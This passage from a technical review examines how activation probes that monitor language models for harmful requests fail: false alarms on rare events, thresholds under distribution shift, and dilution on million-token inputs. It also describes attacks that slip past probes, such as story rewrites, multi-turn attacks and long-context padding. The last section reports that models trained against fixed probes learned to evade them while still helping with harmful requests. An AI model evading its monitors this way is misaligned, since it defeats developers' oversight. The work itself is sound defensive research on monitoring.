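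This argument is plausible but has little direct evidence. Causal signals can also fail to transfer, as Campos and colleagues found with subspaces that controlled a model's verdicts on code. Nobody has compared a large set of causal and non-causal probes on the same shifts, which would settle how much causality helps.

How much it matters what a probe reads also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Matched pairs test a probe for harmful requests more directly than ablation does. If a deception probe reads only a by-product of deception, it could fail to flag deception after a model update, and the model's developers might have no other sign that anything had changed.

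## Thresholds, false alarms and long inputs

A probe that detects the right signal can still be a poor alarm. Harmful prompts are rare, so false alarms can far outnumber true ones even when the probe misclassifies very few harmless prompts.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that 100 of every million prompts are harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of them with a 1% false-positive rate. For every million prompts, it correctly flags 90 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the prompts it flags are harmful.

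This probe is excellent by the usual measure, AUROC. Under the Gaussian formula, catching 90% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate requires a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.61, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.995. Raising the threshold until only 90 harmless prompts trigger an alarm would lower the false-positive rate to 0.009%. The probe would then catch about 45 of the 100 harmful prompts, and two in three alarms would still be false.

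Many classifiers are much worse than this at strict thresholds. ShieldGemma, a text classifier from Google with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 in Llorente-Saguer's study of 12 models, but it caught only 30.4% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The Gaussian formula predicts about 44% for that AUROC. The shortfall probably comes from a minority of harmless prompts with very high scores, since the classifier did worst when the harmless prompts came from XSTest. WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, caught 99.6% on the same data, so size doesn't explain ShieldGemma's low detection rate.

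In an extreme case, a probe with a high AUROC can miss every harmful prompt when the false-positive rate must be low. If every harmful prompt scores above 95% of the harmless ones and below the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95, but the probe catches nothing at any false-positive rate below 5%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that predicts whether an AI agent will follow a prompt injection. The agent attempted each task ten times. The probe's AUROC over individual attempts was 0.922. But when Gao set a threshold meant to raise a false alarm on no more than 5% of tasks, the probe flagged none of the 38 tasks that included an unsafe attempt.

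The threshold had to be strict because the probe could raise a false alarm on any of the ten attempts at each task. If each attempt has a 5% risk of a false alarm and the risks are independent, the risk for the whole task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. With 20 attempts, it is 64.2%. Real attempts at the same task resemble each other, so the true figure is usually lower, but it can't be calculated from the rate for single attempts. Before choosing a threshold, developers therefore have to decide whether to count false alarms per message, conversation or task.

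### Thresholds on new data

The usual way to set a threshold is to score a sample of harmless prompts and pick the value that only 1% or 5% of them exceed. If harmless prompts from real users score higher than those in the sample, a larger share will exceed the threshold, even if the probe ranks unsafe prompts above harmless ones as well as before.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. On real users' messages from ToxicChat, a linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8% of the harmless ones. MTK, a more elaborate detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of reference prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model. If harmless prompts' scores are Gaussian, raising their average by 0.8 standard deviations or nearly doubling their spread is enough to increase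 the false alarm rate from 5% to 20%.

A threshold set on one source of data sometimes works on another. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tested transferred thresholds in models that process both images and text. The false-positive rate was acceptable in 12 of 32 configurations and too high in the other 20, reaching as high as 79% against a target of 5%. A developer needs harmless examples from the new source to tell whether the old threshold will work.

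With such examples, developers can easily restore the intended false-positive rate by scoring them and choosing a new threshold. This recalibration works for any scoring rule, even one that outputs random numbers, because the new threshold is by definition the score that 5% of harmless prompts exceed. But it can't make the probe score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that thresholds set to flag 5% of other harmless prompts flagged 27–31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The researchers then chose new thresholds on half of those safe prompts and tested them on the other half, which brought false alarms back to about 5% for every method. But the share of unsafe prompts caught ranged from 6.2% to 86.0%, depending on the method. Flagging prompts at random would catch 5%, so the worst method had lost nearly all its ability to rank unsafe prompts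 above safe ones, which changing the threshold could not fix.

An average over many attacks can hide a similar loss. Tehabsim and colleagues recalibrated detectors on real users' messages and found that some then missed most attacks of a particular type, even when their AUROC for that type was high. Changing the reference examples to catch more attacks of one type could also make a detector miss more of another.

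Recalibration also needs more data than one might expect. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most α, the number of independent harmless examples must be at least

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

The minimum is therefore 29 harmless examples for a false-alarm rate of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. With only the minimum, the only threshold that qualifies is the highest score in the sample, which may be too strict to catch much. One of Gao's experiments had only 23 independent harmless examples, too few to justify a threshold even at 10%.

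Live traffic supplies plenty of prompts but no labels, so a sample used to set the threshold may include harmful prompts. If the threshold is meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts, 100 harmful prompts in a million barely change it. But at a false alarm rate of 0.009%, the threshold should flag only about 90 harmless prompts in a million. The harmful prompts would outnumber these, and leaving them in the sample would push the threshold too high.

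### From token scores to one verdict

A linear probe can score every token in a prompt, and a prompt can have from a few tokens to a million. The rule that combines those scores affects both missed attacks and false alarms, and its effect grows with prompt length.

Suppose each of the 20 tokens in a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is zero. The first three columns of numbers below show the combined score as more harmless text is added around the request. The last column shows the score for a harmless 1,000-token prompt in which a single technical term scores 4.

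| Rule | Request in 50 tokens | Request in 1,000 tokens | Request in 900,000 tokens | Harmless, one stray term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 4.0 | 3.9 | −0.7 | 2.7 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −0.5 |

The mean dilutes the request almost immediately as the prompt grows. An attention-weighted mean reduces this dilution by weighting each token by eᵃ, where a is a second learned number, the token's importance. In the example, tokens that score 4 have an importance of 8 and the rest have 0, so each important token counts as much as 2,981 ordinary ones. This is more than enough in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but in a prompt of 900,000, the ordinary tokens still outweigh the request by about 15 to one.

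Taking the maximum score avoids dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the maximum flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. Averaging over a short window before taking the maximum removes isolated spikes, but longer prompts still have more chances of a false alarm because they contain more windows.

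The rule for scoring a text from its tokens should also be the same in training and in use, because a direction that separates the classes at the end of a text may not separate them in the middle. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions to the last token of each text, then scored every token along the same direction and kept the maximum. This did worse than scoring only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC.

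### Short training prompts and million-token inputs

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini had to deal with all of these problems. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short, single messages. The test data included several shifts:

- harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks, such as how a historical breach worked
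- conversations that become malicious only after several turns
- attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, or rewritten by a language model as part of a story
- very long prompts, made by surrounding a request with whole code repositories

The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the malicious request could come before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

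The researchers chose each threshold on separate validation data, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. All figures in the table are percentages of test prompts.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
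| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 2.4 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Attention within windows | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 |

The linear probe with a mean caught 86% of short attacks and fewer than 1% of long ones. The attention probe had the same weakness, although it did well on short prompts and jailbreaks. When its weighted average was replaced with a maximum after training, it caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

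Kramár and colleagues' main solution was to compute attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and take the highest. They also designed MultiMax, which uses several learned scoring directions, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds the results. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at similar ones. The performance difference between its final design and the windowed attention probe was well within the noise.

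The windowed probe came close to the attention probe trained on long prompts, which was 22 times as expensive to train.

Better handling of length didn't solve the other shifts. The windowed probe missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, so more data might help the probe detect them. Detection of rewritten attacks may be harder to improve, because an attacker can always try another rewrite.

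Even a false-positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary short prompts means 7,000 false alarms per million. When Kramár and colleagues cut the weight on missed attacks to a fifth of its value, the windowed probe flagged only 0.2% of these prompts but missed 17% of short attacks, about twice as many as before.

Some of the variation between probes came from the random weights at which training starts. The researchers therefore trained each design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, although the median improvement was only 0.3. Choosing a good design mattered much more, since the best one beat the linear mean probe by about 4 points. The seed they picked was also often much worse on the test data than the best available seed. A result from a single training run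 of a nonlinear probe may therefore be unusually good or bad.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

In a cascade, a probe classifies the prompts it scores very low or very high, and a language model classifies the rest. With this setup, Kramár and colleagues got a lower test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges of most of the combinations they tested overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

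The reported share of prompts sent to Flash is 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If every prompt cost the same to check, a fiftyfold saving would mean sending only 2%. The prompts on which the probe was uncertain may have been shorter than average, and so cheaper to check.

A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose a language model reviews every alarm from the probe that raised 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, and confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so nearly half are now real, and the language model has read only about 1% of the traffic. This calculation assumes that the probe and the language model make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both are likely to struggle with the same prompts, such as legitimate security work, so the actual improvement will be smaller.

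A cascade also can't catch attacks that the probe confidently scores as harmless. If a mean probe gives a long attack nearly the same score as ordinary code, the cascade won't send it to the language model.

### Several pieces of evidence

Probes that average scores over windows can still raise false alarms on technical vocabulary. If the importance weights favor some tokens strongly enough, a single token can dominate its window's weighted average, much as it would dominate a maximum. This matters in biology and chemistry, where harmless expert conversations use the same terms as dangerous ones.

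In April 2026, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* proposed training probes to use evidence from more than one place in a conversation. A linear probe scores each token, and the method averages the scores over every window of 16 consecutive tokens. During training, the conversation's score is the average of its eight highest window scores, which keeps the single highest from dominating. Training also penalizes uneven window scores, but only in harmless conversations, because a real attack may be concentrated in a few places and applying the penalty to harmful conversations made the probes worse.

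Eight windows don't necessarily contain eight separate pieces of evidence, because the windows overlap. One token belongs to as many as 16 of them, so a single extreme score could raise all eight. But averaging gives that score only a sixteenth of the weight in each window, and the penalty further discourages such spikes.

At a fixed 1% false-positive rate, the new probe detected 35.55% more harmful conversations than strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives. This increase is relative, so if an earlier probe detected 50% of harmful conversations, the new one would detect about 68%. AUROC on Llama rose only from 0.974 to 0.982.

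The new method's advantage over the windowed attention design from the Gemini work was much larger when the harmful and harmless conversations were all about biology than when the harmless ones were ordinary chatbot use. The researchers compared the two methods using a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. With ordinary chatbot use as the harmless examples, the new method scored 96.0 out of 100 on Llama and the Gemini design scored 93.4. On the biology conversations, the new method scored 68.3 and the Gemini design scored 19.6.

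The new method had a smaller advantage in a direct test of technical terms. The researchers put 64 alarming biological terms into innocent contexts, such as crossword clues and spelling corrections, and kept 448 prompts that were clearly harmless. Every probe and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on these than on the main tests. The new method beat the closest earlier one by 0.015 AUROC on Llama and 0.027 on Qwen, but it came second overall on both. It still raised false alarms on long expert discussions, where technical terms appear throughout, and on questions about how to win a computer game in which the player spreads a virus. Requiring more evidence helps prevent false alarms from a single stray word, but a long harmless conversation can contain enough of these words to trigger one.

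### Training a model against its probe

Developers can also train a model to lower a probe's score, but the model may do so by changing its activations so that the probe misses bad behaviour, rather than by behaving better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports both outcomes. When the researchers kept the harmfulness probes fixed, the models learned to evade the probes completely while still helping with harmful requests. When they kept updating the probes as the model changed, harmful behaviour fell substantially, and a similar procedure raised one model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New linear probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty afterwards, with AUROCs close to those on the original models. However, the less harmful models rarely refused outright and often produced garbled text instead, and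 the researchers tested the new probes on data similar to the probes' training data. The results justify further study of this kind of training, but a low score on a probe used in training is no longer independent evidence that the model is safe.
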